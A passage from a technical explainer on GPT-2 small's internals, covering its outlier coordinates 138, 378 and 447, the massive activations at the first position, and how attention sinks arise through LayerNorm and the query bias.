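# Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks in GPT-2 small

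## GPT-2 small's internal state and its three anomalies

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Researchers who study how language models work inside still use it because anyone can download it and examine its internals on an ordinary computer.

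GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token of its input. The numbers at indices 138, 378 and 447 are far larger or far more variable than the rest, and they become enormous at the first position, where the one at index 447 reaches about 3,000. The first position also receives more than half of the attention in most layers, whatever token is there. Different researchers found these anomalies while working on different problems and gave them different names.

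### From text to a vector of 768 numbers

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of 50,257. The model holds two tables of vectors. One has a row of 768 numbers for each token on the list, and the other has a row of 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions that an input can have. Training sets the entries of both. The model looks up the row for a token and the row for its position and adds them:

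$$x_i^{(0)} = e_i + p_i$$

Here $i$ is the position, counted from 0, $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at that position, and $p_i$ is the position embedding. Engineers call this a learned absolute position embedding. It is "absolute" because row 5 always goes to position 5, however long the input is, so the first position of every text gets the same vector $p_0$.

The sum then passes through 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed curve to each of those numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768. Neither the attention layer nor the MLP overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

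$$y = x^{(n)} + \mathrm{Attn}_n(\mathrm{LN}(x^{(n)})), \qquad x^{(n+1)} = y + \mathrm{MLP}_n(\mathrm{LN}(y))$$

LN stands for layer normalization, explained below. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Hidden state $n$ is the stream after $n$ blocks, so hidden state 0 is the sum of the two embeddings and hidden state 12 is the final output. Since every update is an addition, a large number that one block puts into coordinate 447 stays there until a later block cancels it.

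At the end the model normalizes the vector once more and takes its dot product with every row of the token table, which gives a score for each possible next token. Most recent models no longer use the same table for input and output (McCormick, 2025).

### The attention formula

Each attention layer has 12 heads, which run in parallel and work with vectors of 64 numbers (768 divided by 12). Write $z_i$ for the normalized stream at position $i$. A head computes from it a query, a key and a value:

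$$q_i = z_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = z_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = z_i W_V + b_V$$

The three $W$ matrices have 768 rows and 64 columns. The three $b$ vectors are learned biases, the same at every position and for every text. To decide how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

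$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{m=0}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Dividing the scores by 8, the square root of 64, keeps them in a moderate range. The layer joins the 12 outputs into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another matrix, adds a bias, and adds the result to the stream.

The weights $A_{ij}$ in these formulas are positive and sum to 1 over $j$, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. Position 0 can therefore attend only to itself, and its vector depends only on its own token and $p_0$.

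GPT-2 small has a query bias $b_Q$, which many later architectures leave out. It adds $b_Q \cdot k_j$ to the score of position $j$, whichever position is attending. If one key lines up well with the bias, every attending position shifts attention towards it.

### LayerNorm

Layer normalization, usually written LayerNorm, rescales a vector before an attention layer or an MLP takes it in. For coordinate $d$ of a vector $x$,

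$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_d = g_d\,\frac{x_d - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_d, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{c} x_c, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{c} (x_c - \mu)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and standard deviation run over the 768 coordinates of a single vector at a single position, and not over different tokens. The gain $g_d$ and the bias $b_d$ are learned, one of each per coordinate, and each of the model's 25 LayerNorms (two per block and one at the end) has its own set.

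Suppose, in round numbers, that coordinate 447 is 3,000 and the other 767 are close to zero. The mean is then about 4 and the standard deviation about 108. Normalization turns the 3,000 into roughly 28 before the gain is applied, which is the largest value any coordinate of a 768-number vector can have at that point. It also shrinks everything else in the vector by a factor of about 108, so the next attention layer or MLP receives a close approximation to a vector with one nonzero coordinate. The real vector has other large entries, but the estimate is about right. *The curious case of the BOS token* (Dial, 2025), a walk through the model's activations with many plots, reports a measured reduction by a factor of roughly 100.

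### A column, a cell and a row

A hidden state can be written as a table with one row per position in the text and one column per coordinate. In GPT-2 small, the outlier dimensions are columns of this table, the massive activations are a few single cells, and the attention sink is one row.

Researchers found the odd columns while studying word similarity. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Earlier measurements had shown that almost any two words have a similarity close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer, even though the model can tell words apart. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into 768 contributions, one per coordinate, and averaged each over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Three coordinates supplied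 97% of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel used the term rogue dimensions for such coordinates, whose values lie far from zero on average and vary much more than those of the others. The more common name now is outlier dimensions, the term used by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the odd cells massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An activation here is one number in a hidden state, at one position and one coordinate. By their definition, which they call loose, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, they counted at most four among some 40,000 activations. The positions that have them differ from model to model,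 and in GPT-2 only the starting token does. Dial's plots show coordinate 447 near 3,000 at that token in GPT-2 small, while activations at later positions are typically about 100 times smaller.

The anomalous row is the first one, because other positions give the first position an unusually large share of their attention. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described this effect in 2023, in work on running language models over very long texts. To save memory, such a system discards the oldest positions as new ones arrive, and they found that output quality collapsed once the first few positions were gone. They named these positions attention sinks because other positions had been attending to them heavily regardless of what they contained. For GPT-2 small, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured how much attention positions in the second half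 of a 40-token input give to the first position. The average over all heads in blocks 3 to 10, numbered from 1, was 0.563. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would give the first one about 0.03.

The three anomalies overlap in GPT-2 small. Ran-Milo and colleagues looked for extreme coordinates in the vector that block 0 produces from the first position embedding, and found exactly 138, 378 and 447. These are also the outlier dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, and their values at the first position, the attention sink, are the massive activations.

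The definitions don't require outlier dimensions and massive activations to occur in the same coordinates, and in some other models they don't. Sun and colleagues searched LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B for outlier coordinates, using a criterion that Tim Dettmers and colleagues proposed in 2022 while compressing models into low-precision numbers. They found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

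*From Attention to Activation* (2024) argues that outliers and first-position attention are unrelated and need separate remedies, even within the GPT-2 family. In GPT2-Medium, the next size up, it describes the same few coordinates as outliers at every position, with the most extreme values at the first. The argument rests on the outliers at ordinary positions, which an attention sink at position 0 does not explain. The paper grants that a link is plausible for the extreme values at the first position, so the same coordinate may well have one cause there and another at later positions.

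### Why a special coordinate is a surprise

GPT-2 small's extreme values are puzzling mainly because they fall on single coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why this is unexpected.

Apart from LayerNorm, every part of the model that takes something from the residual stream multiplies the stream by a full matrix, and every part that adds something to it does so through a full matrix as well. Now choose any rotation of 768-dimensional space and call its matrix $R$. Rotate everything that goes into the stream: the two embedding tables, the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs, and their output biases. The stream at each position then holds $xR$ where it used to hold $x$. Next, put the inverse rotation $R^\top$ in front of every matrix that takes something out. A head that used to compute $xW_Q$ now computes

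$$(xR)(R^\top W_Q) = xW_Q$$

which is the same query as before. The final scores come out the same too, since the rotation in the stream and the rotation in the token table cancel in the dot product. Every number in the stream has changed, and no prediction has.

Rotating a state of (3000, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2121, 2121), which has the same length but no coordinate that stands out. In 768 dimensions, a value of 3,000 along a randomly chosen direction would show up as about 108 in each coordinate, because its size is divided by the square root of 768. If training had no preference among rotated versions of the model, we would expect to find this spread-out pattern. In GPT-2 small, the large values are instead concentrated at three fixed indices. The residual stream therefore appears to have a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that mean more than arbitrary directions do, even though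 it ought not to have one.

Inside an MLP, the model applies its activation function to each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so a rotation there would change the result, and single neurons can have meanings of their own. In the residual stream, only LayerNorm depends on the choice of coordinates, and only in two of its steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying each coordinate by its own gain. Dividing by the standard deviation is unaffected by rotation, because the standard deviation depends only on the vector's length once the mean is gone, and rotations preserve length. Elhage and colleagues removed the two coordinate-dependent steps from a model of their own, leaving one gain for the whole vector, and found that random rotations then changed its loss (its average prediction error) by a negligible amount. The rotation argument therefore holds in practice, but it doesn't explain what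 breaks the symmetry during training. They suspect the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

### What a complete list would have to contain

Whether any of this matters beyond GPT-2 small depends on why one studies a model's internals. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, sets the ambitious goal of justified confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing cannot justify that confidence, because no test covers every input. The paper proposes that a list of every feature in the model might, where a feature is one of the basic things the network represents. With such a list, one could make statements such as "no feature of this kind takes part in that computation". This aim is called enumerative safety.

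Showing that a feature is absent is not enough, as the same paper concedes, because a model that represents the world will have to represent deception too. The useful claims are about which features feed into which computations. Both kinds of claim require a complete list of features, and anyone compiling one for GPT-2 small has to decide how to treat coordinates 138, 378 and 447. At the first position, these coordinates make up most of the vector's length.

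We could treat these anomalies as part of the computation and give them their own entries, or set them aside as residue of the training process. Macocco and colleagues support the first option for the last layer of many modern models, where they conclude that outlier dimensions implement a simple rule of continuing to predict frequent words. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah offer some support for the second. The models they trained with scrambled coordinates performed as well as the ordinary one, so they regard the alignment with single coordinates as a side effect.

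These two findings are compatible. A rule for predicting frequent words could work just as well along a direction that spans several coordinates, in which case the rule would be mechanism and its position on one coordinate an accident. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as constants that barely change with the input and that the larger models they tested cannot do without. Such a constant carries no information about the text, so it looks like a poor candidate for a feature, but a list of features that omits it leaves out something the model's predictions depend on.

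## Dimensions 138, 378 and 447: how large, where, and what they carry

At the first position of any text, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 have extreme values that barely change between texts. At later positions, they have moderate values that are still unusual for the model and vary with the token. Much of the literature calls both kinds of value "outliers", so it helps to treat them separately.

### Size at the first position, block by block

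Coordinate 447 is the best documented of the three. It starts small, and the MLP of block 2 (or block 1, if the published plots count layers from 1) produces most of its growth towards 3,000. Sun and colleagues plotted the three largest magnitudes after every block for several families of models, including GPT-2, and found the same general pattern in all of them. The largest values appear within the first few blocks, stay nearly constant through the middle, and disappear in the last block. They also credit Timkey and van Schijndel with finding activations of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer, so most of the fall must come after that layer.

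Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, ran GPT-2 small on 128-token passages and found extremes "of order 3000" in coordinates 447, 378 and 138. Li also found that, at the first position, the largest jump in the size of the values comes two layers before the largest jump in attention, so the extreme values are in place before attention concentrates there.

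| Coordinate | At the first position | At later positions | Over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 | about 3,000 | roughly 100 times smaller | jumps in one early MLP, stays high, gone after block 11 |
| 378 | extreme, no separate figure reported | no separate figure reported | no separate curve reported |
| 138 | extreme, no separate figure reported | no average reported; in the token table, higher for common tokens | no separate curve reported |

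Some of the missing figures can be estimated. Ran-Milo and colleagues define a vector they call the effective positional encoding (EPE), which is the first position embedding plus what the MLP of block 0 makes of it:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_0 = p_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_0)$$

Each of the three coordinates in this vector lies more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. If Ran-Milo and colleagues took the standard deviation over all 768 coordinates, the squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, add up to 768. The three coordinates account for at least 675 of that total, so none of them can lie more than about 18 standard deviations from the mean, and their distances from it must be within about a fifth of one another. The other 765 coordinates lie on average no more than about a third of a standard deviation from the mean.

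The three coordinates don't seem to stay equal in size. If each were 3,000 and every other entry were zero, the vector's standard deviation would be about 187, and LayerNorm would shrink it by that factor. The measured reduction at the first position is closer to 100, about what coordinate 447 would produce by itself. Coordinates 138 and 378 are therefore probably much smaller than coordinate 447 by the middle blocks, and Li's "order 3000" is best read as describing the largest of the three.

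The largest value at the first position fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000 when training of the published model continued.

### Which rule picks which coordinates

Ran-Milo and colleagues count a coordinate of the EPE as massive if its absolute value exceeds the mean absolute value by at least three standard deviations. Only dimensions 138, 378 and 447 qualify, and a threshold of five or ten standard deviations would select the same three. Applying the rule requires no input text, because the EPE depends only on the model's weights.

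The definition by Sun and colleagues applies to a running model and requires a value about 1,000 times the median. A value of 3,000 meets this ratio only if the median is 3 or less, which is plausible in the early blocks of GPT-2 small. Ordinary values grow in later blocks, as described below, so the same 3,000 may miss the strict ratio there. Sun and colleagues allow for values "around" the threshold, and they count GPT-2 among the models with massive activations without naming the coordinates.

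Li took the three largest coordinates in GPT-2 small's hidden states, without stating a cut-off, and they were the same three that stand out in the EPE. So the calculation from the weights agrees with the ranking of values in real text. Neither paper reports the individual values needed to check whether 138 and 378 each pass the threshold of Sun and colleagues.

More dimensions count as outliers if the criterion is a consistently unusual value at every position instead of an extreme value at one. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of simple statistics by the AI safety company Conjecture, includes an animation of GPT-2 small's residual stream that covers the first 64 dimensions and the first 64 tokens of a text. Two dimensions stand out, one strongly positive and one strongly negative, and both keep their values across tokens and blocks. Neither can be 138, 378 or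 447, because the animation stops at index 63. GPT-2 small therefore has at least two more dimensions with large, steady offsets, which are not in either list of extremes.

### The position decides, whatever the token

Many experiments, including Li's, begin every passage with the same special marker token, which makes it easy to mistake the extreme values for a property of that token.

The EPE is the most direct evidence against that reading, because the three extremes appear in it even though its calculation uses no token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar result for the attention sink. When they set the first token's embedding to zero and kept its position embedding, average attention to the first position only fell from 0.563 to 0.561. When they kept the token and replaced the first position embedding with the second, it fell to 0.017. These numbers measure attention, not activations,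 but they agree with the EPE result.

Hidden states at the first position are also nearly the same whatever the token is. In hidden states 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens at position 0, compared with 0.623 between tokens at other positions. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the first token changes the vector by only a small fraction of its length.

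In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, Sun and colleagues report massive activations at the starting token and also at the first full stop or newline, wherever it falls. Position alone cannot explain the activations at the full stop or newline.

### Moderate offsets at every other position

An MLP applies the same weights and biases at every position, so any large weights that let coordinate 447 reach 3,000 at the first position also act on every other token. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs also shift coordinate 447 at positions well inside a sentence, but by a much smaller amount. Their output matrices have unusually large weights into this coordinate, and their output biases are large there too.

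This offset does not seem to attract attention as the extreme value does. Li ranked positions by the size of their values in the massive coordinates and by how much attention they receive. The rank correlation was −0.11 for GPT-2, compared with 0.29 for Pythia-410m and 0.34 for Llama-3-8B. The first position is only one of the 128 ranked, so the correlation mostly describes the others, where a larger value in these coordinates does not go with more attention.

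Some offsets are present before the first block runs. In the token embedding table, certain coordinates have a mean far from zero and vary little, so nearly every token starts with a similar offset in them. Most of these coordinates are ones that the position embedding table also uses. In one group of coordinates, the position table changes strongly with position, in smooth waves, and it is close to zero in the rest. The token table varies less in that group, which suggests that training has largely divided the coordinates between token and position information. The division is incomplete, and it is unclear why the token table's means are so far from zero in those coordinates.

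Coordinate 138 does not fit this pattern. Its entries in the position table are small, but its token entries have a mean far from zero and vary more than usual. Its extreme value at the first position is therefore unlikely to come directly from $p_0$, and the MLPs must supply most of it. The next section explains how.

### Coordinate 138 and word frequency

At ordinary positions, coordinate 138 carries information about token frequency. Its entry in the token table is higher for common tokens than for rare ones. It is also higher for tokens early in the vocabulary list, which is built so that common tokens come first, and for tokens with short embedding vectors, which tend to be common too. There are a few exceptions, including fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of characters from a mobile game. The frequency counts come from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's unreleased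 training data, so some of the exceptions may reflect differences between the two datasets.

The LayerNorm gains suggest that the model uses this number heavily. In many blocks, the LayerNorm before the MLP multiplies coordinate 138 by a much higher gain than other coordinates. Conjecture found that the gains in GPT2-Medium cluster around 0.45, with some outliers, so most coordinates there are roughly halved on the way into a block.

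One possible explanation is that coordinate 138 holds an initial estimate of how likely each token is in general, which the rest of the model then adjusts to the context. The length of a token's embedding vector or the direction of the average token embedding could play this role instead. The three are only partly correlated, so token frequency may well lie along a direction that involves several coordinates, with 138 the most conspicuous.

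Because GPT-2 small also scores predictions with the token table, coordinate 138 could influence them directly. Its contribution to the score of a candidate token $t$ is

$$h_{138}\, e_{t,138}$$

where $h$ is the normalized final state and $e_t$ the row for token $t$. Suppose $h_{138}$ is positive. Common tokens have higher entries at 138 than rare ones, so they gain relative to rare ones, by an amount that grows with $h_{138}$. A negative value would do the opposite. This is only what the weights make possible, and showing that GPT-2 small works this way would require measuring $h_{138}$ across many texts.

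Macocco and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in eight models other than GPT-2, each with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo, Qwen, OPT, Gemma and StableLM families. They counted a coordinate of the last layer as an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 passages was among the top 1% of all values in that layer, and found between 4 and 38 per model. When they set every other last-layer coordinate to zero in Pythia-12B, the number of different tokens it predicted over the 50,000 passages fell from 7,504 to 195, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times. Five of the eight models showed this kind of pattern consistently, while OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B departed from it in different ways.

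These results apply only loosely to GPT-2 small. Most of the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues found were not outliers in earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, the extremes arise in the early blocks, and the offsets in Conjecture's animation persist throughout the model. The strongest reason to expect a similar mechanism is the frequency gradient in GPT-2 small's token table.

Earlier work on BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, also connected extreme coordinates with token frequency. The size of the extreme values rose with the frequency of the input token, though this link weakened in later layers. Removing the extreme coordinates seemed to make BERT predict frequent tokens more often, the reverse of what Macocco and colleagues found. They suggest that differences in architecture and in the criteria for choosing coordinates may explain the disagreement.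 GPT-2 small uses the same token table for input and output, so a coordinate that marks common inputs could also favour common outputs.

### The full stop

Timkey and van Schijndel looked for other triggers by plotting the values of rogue dimensions over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia. For each model they took the dimension with the highest variance in layer 11 and coloured its values by whether the token was at position 0, a full stop, or neither. In all four models, these dimensions were especially sensitive to full stops, position 0, or both.

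In GPT-2, the full stop can have at most a moderate effect, because only the starting token has massive activations. The sensitivity to punctuation and the link with frequency may also overlap, since the full stop is one of the most common tokens in English. Separating them would require comparing full stops with other tokens that are about as common.

### Growth over depth, and why averages leave out the first position

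Ordinary positions also have large values by the end of the model. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the residual stream across its 768 coordinates rises from about 2 after block 0 to nearly 16 after block 11. The length of the vector, with its mean removed, is the standard deviation times the square root of 768, so it grows from about 55 to 440. That is about 20% per block on average, with faster growth in the later blocks. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 48 blocks, growth is steadier, at about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41.

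A likely reason is LayerNorm. Each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, which does not directly show the original vector's length. Erasing something from the stream requires subtracting exactly the right amount, which is hard without that length. It is easier to write new information at a larger size so that it outweighs the old.

The weights partly fit this explanation. Conjecture found that the matrices that write into the residual stream grow from block to block, while those that read from it stay constant or start large and then settle. The growth was much stronger in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 than in the two larger ones. In GPT-2 XL, feeding random vectors of a fixed size into the MLPs of blocks 30 to 43 produces outputs that grow at the same rate as the real ones, so at least some of the growth comes from the weights, regardless of what the stream contains. These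 results don't explain why training produced such weights.

Researchers who measure this growth usually leave the first position out of the average. The length of its vector follows a different curve, climbing steeply in the early blocks, levelling off, and declining near the end. In GPT-2 XL it starts to shrink after block 35, while the vectors at other positions keep growing. The first vector can also distort the mean. In a text of 40 tokens where 39 vectors have length 100 and the first has length 3,000, the average is about 172, well above the length of the other 39.

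The same explanation accounts for the late decline. The vector at the first position is almost the same in every text, so the last blocks can cancel the extreme value by writing a fixed amount with the opposite sign. This would be unreliable at a position where the vector's length varies. The cancellation is useful because the model has to predict the second token from hidden state 12 at the first position. If coordinate 447 were still at 3,000 there, the final LayerNorm would shrink everything else by a factor of about 100, and the first token would have little effect on the prediction.

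## How the first position comes to receive over half of the attention

Extreme values appear at the first position of GPT-2 small before attention concentrates there. Heads in the later blocks have weights that turn those values into a high attention score. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied this process mainly through the model's weights, then changed parts of the model to see whether the attention changed too. In *The curious case of the BOS token*, Dial followed coordinate 447 through the model on a ten-word advertising line. The two accounts are compatible on most steps, but they identify different MLPs as the source of the extreme values.

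### A vector that hardly depends on the text

The first position can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is the value vector $z_0 W_V + b_V$. The attention layer therefore multiplies the normalized vector there by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed shift. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of newer models, describes the same simplification and argues that this fixed map steers the first token towards massive activations.

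The vector at the first position depends on only two things, its token and $p_0$, and only $p_0$ is the same in every text, so training can produce weights that respond to it reliably. The effective positional encoding, $\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$, isolates the response of the first MLP. Written out for a single coordinate $d$, the MLP's part is

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)_d = \sum_{n=1}^{3072} \phi(w_n \cdot p_i + a_n)\, o_{n,d} + \beta_d$$

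where $w_n$ and $a_n$ are the input weights and bias of neuron $n$, $\phi$ is the fixed curve, $o_{n,d}$ is the neuron's output weight into coordinate $d$, and $\beta_d$ is a bias. A coordinate becomes extreme when the neurons that $p_i$ activates have large output weights of the same sign into it. Coordinate 138 can therefore be extreme in $\mathrm{EPE}_0$ even though its entry in $p_0$ is small. Other position embeddings activate different neurons, or the same ones less strongly, and do not produce the same extremes.

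*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found a simpler version of this in BERT-base. It traced an outlier coordinate to the embedding of the first position, where that coordinate was already the smallest entry in the vector. The other position embeddings and the token embeddings did not have this outlier.

### How well the EPE describes what block 0 does

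The EPE is a calculation on the weights, and the real MLP never receives a position embedding alone. It receives a token and a position added together. To check the approximation, Ran-Milo and colleagues defined the net positional signal, which is the difference that the position embedding makes to the MLP's result when a token is present:

$$N_i = \big[x_i^{(0)} + \mathrm{MLP}_0(x_i^{(0)})\big] - \big[e_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_i)\big]$$

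Since $x_i^{(0)} = e_i + p_i$, this simplifies to

$$N_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_i + p_i) - \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_i)$$

If the MLP were a plain matrix multiplication, the last two terms would reduce to $\mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$, and $N_i$ would equal the EPE. The two differ because the curve $\phi$ makes the position's effect depend on the token. For example, if $\phi$ turned every negative number into zero, and a neuron received −1 from the token and 3 from the position, the position would add 2 to the neuron's output with the token present and 3 without it.

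Over 300 texts, the median cosine similarity between $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ and $N_i$ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. The value at the first position mostly reflects three coordinates, 138, 378 and 447, which account for at least 88% of the squared distance from the mean in $\mathrm{EPE}_0$. Two vectors that agree on these three will have a cosine close to 1 even if they differ on most of the other 765. The result still shows that the token barely affects the three extreme values, and the explanation of the sink requires only that.

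This comparison also leaves out LayerNorm and the attention layer of block 0. When Ran-Milo and colleagues included both, the median cosine at the first position fell to 0.76, and the middle 80% of cases lay between 0.67 and 0.80. They tested only the first position because attention at every other position mixes in earlier tokens. At a cosine of 0.76, about 58% of the squared length of the real signal lies along the EPE. They regard this as support for the EPE, but it supports a looser claim, that the EPE captures the main direction of what block 0 writes at the first position and leaves a sizeable remainder. A stronger reason to trust the calculation is that the largest values in the running model occur in the same three coordinates.

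### Block 0 or block 2

Ran-Milo and colleagues say the extreme values originate in block 0. Dial plotted coordinate 447 after each attention layer and MLP, and attributed its growth to "the MLP in layer 2". The layer numbers in Dial's post go up to 11 and the model has 12 layers, so the numbering most likely starts at 0, which would make layer 2 block 2.

Dial also followed the calculation inside that MLP. The matrix multiplication turns the normalized vector into 3,072 numbers, of which only a few are large, and the activation function preserves these few. Their output weights into coordinate 447 match them in sign, so the products add up, and the output bias has the same sign. A small group of neurons therefore produces most of the MLP's output at coordinate 447. Dial finds it odd that weights this large survived training, which included a penalty on large weights, and concludes that the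 pressure to make coordinate 447 large must have been substantial.

LayerNorm helps to reconcile the two accounts. It gives every vector the same length before applying the gains (the square root of 768, or about 27.7), so the MLP of block 2 can respond only to a vector's direction, not its original size. Block 0 could give the first position a direction that no other position has, and a few neurons in block 2 could respond to that direction by writing a number near 3,000. The coordinates would then be extreme relative to the rest of their vector after block 0, but extreme in absolute size only after block 2.

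Measurements of vector length fit this sequence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 small the vector at the first position is more than ten times longer than those at other positions, except in the early layers and the final one. If block 0 had already produced values in the thousands, the early layers would show the same difference.

Ran-Milo and colleagues state that later MLPs process the positional signal in a similar way to the first, "though more weakly". That is hard to reconcile with a jump to 3,000 in block 2, unless they mean that the later MLPs matter less for attention. Moving the signal from the first position to the second after block 0, then checking whether coordinate 447 reaches 3,000 at the second position, would settle the question. Ran-Milo and colleagues did move the signal, as described below, but reported only the effect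 on attention.

The component that produces the jump differs across the GPT-2 family. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the length of the first position's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 in a single step, and attributes this to the attention in the layer it numbers 3. At the first position an attention layer only applies a fixed matrix and a shift, so it can produce the jump there as an MLP does.

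### What LayerNorm does to a very large number

Attention heads receive the stream after LayerNorm, so the size of an extreme value matters only through what remains of it after normalization. Suppose that one coordinate has the value $a$ and the other 767 are exactly zero. The mean is $a/768$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{a^2}{768} - \frac{a^2}{768^2}} = \frac{a\sqrt{767}}{768}$$

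For $a = 3{,}000$ this gives the 108 worked out earlier. The normalized value of the large coordinate is

$$\frac{a - a/768}{\sigma} = \frac{767\,a}{768}\cdot\frac{768}{a\sqrt{767}} = \sqrt{767} \approx 27.7$$

The $a$ cancels, and the result is 27.7 whether the coordinate was 3,000, 1,000 or 5. In a real vector the other coordinates are not zero. If they have a standard deviation of $s$, the large coordinate comes out at roughly

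$$\frac{27.7}{\sqrt{1 + 768\,s^2/a^2}}$$

which approaches 27.7 once $a$ is much larger than $28s$. The table gives the values for $s = 3$, an assumed figure in the range of the early blocks.

| Value of the large coordinate | Standard deviation of the vector | Large coordinate after normalization | A difference of 3 between two other coordinates, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
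| 100 | 4.7 | 21.3 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.2 | 27.6 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 | 108.2 | 27.7 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the increase in the normalized value comes before the coordinate reaches 300. Beyond that, a larger coordinate mainly shrinks the rest of the normalized vector, including any information the first position still carries about its own token. The gain $g_{447}$ then multiplies the 27.7 by a constant, without affecting the saturation.

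This makes the size of coordinate 447 hard to explain. Dial reasons that for the value to reach 3,000, training must still have been pushing it up at 2,950, and suggests that the push came from all the later tokens, whose attention has to go somewhere. But by the formula above, going from 2,950 to 3,000 raises the normalized value by less than 0.001, so the effect on the attention score would create almost no pressure to grow further. The pressure might come from the slight further shrinking of the other normalized coordinates, or the growth might come from the optimizer, which Dial also suspects. When the value fell to about 1,000 with continued training, the normalized value would have changed only from 27.7 to 27.6, leaving the head's input at that coordinate almost the same.

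Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation, which differs from vector to vector, with one fixed number per LayerNorm, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. With a fixed divisor, a coordinate's contribution to the attention score grows in proportion to its size instead of saturating. In GPT-2 Medium modified this way, the first vector's length stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers instead of reaching 3,600. The share of heads that gave the first position at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most of the sink remained without the extreme length. The retraining included a term that penalized differences in size between positions, which could have reduced the length by itself, but they report the same change in runs without it.

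### The four parts of an attention score

In an attention score, the query and the key each consist of a part that depends on the stream and a constant bias. Multiplying out their dot product gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{(z_i W_Q)\cdot(z_j W_K)}_{\text{depends on } i \text{ and } j} + \underbrace{(z_i W_Q)\cdot b_K}_{\text{depends on } i} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot(z_j W_K)}_{\text{depends on } j} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot b_K}_{\text{constant}}$$

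The softmax is taken over the scores between one position $i$ and all the positions $j$ it can attend to. Adding the same amount $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so they have no effect on attention. Setting GPT-2's key bias to zero would therefore leave every attention weight unchanged.

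In Dial's data, most queries in head 0 of block 7 have a negative dot product with the key of the first position, although this position attracts attention. Dial found that these scores are negative only because of the key bias. The bias lowers the scores of all positions by the same amount, so the first position still has the highest score.

Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the sink mainly to the third term, which they call the source-agnostic shift:

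$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (z_j W_K)$$

The shift is the same whichever position is attending, so it suits a sink, where later positions containing very different tokens all have to favour the same target.

How large does the shift have to be? Take a head with 30 positions to choose from, 29 of which have equal scores. For the remaining one to receive a weight of 0.563, the measured average, its score after division by 8 must be higher by

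$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.563 \times 29}{0.437}\right) \approx 3.6$$

so its dot product must be higher by about 29. Real heads vary around the average, and the other 29 scores are never equal, but the estimate gives a sense of scale.

### Why the query bias favours the first position

The shift can also be written as a sum over the 768 coordinates:

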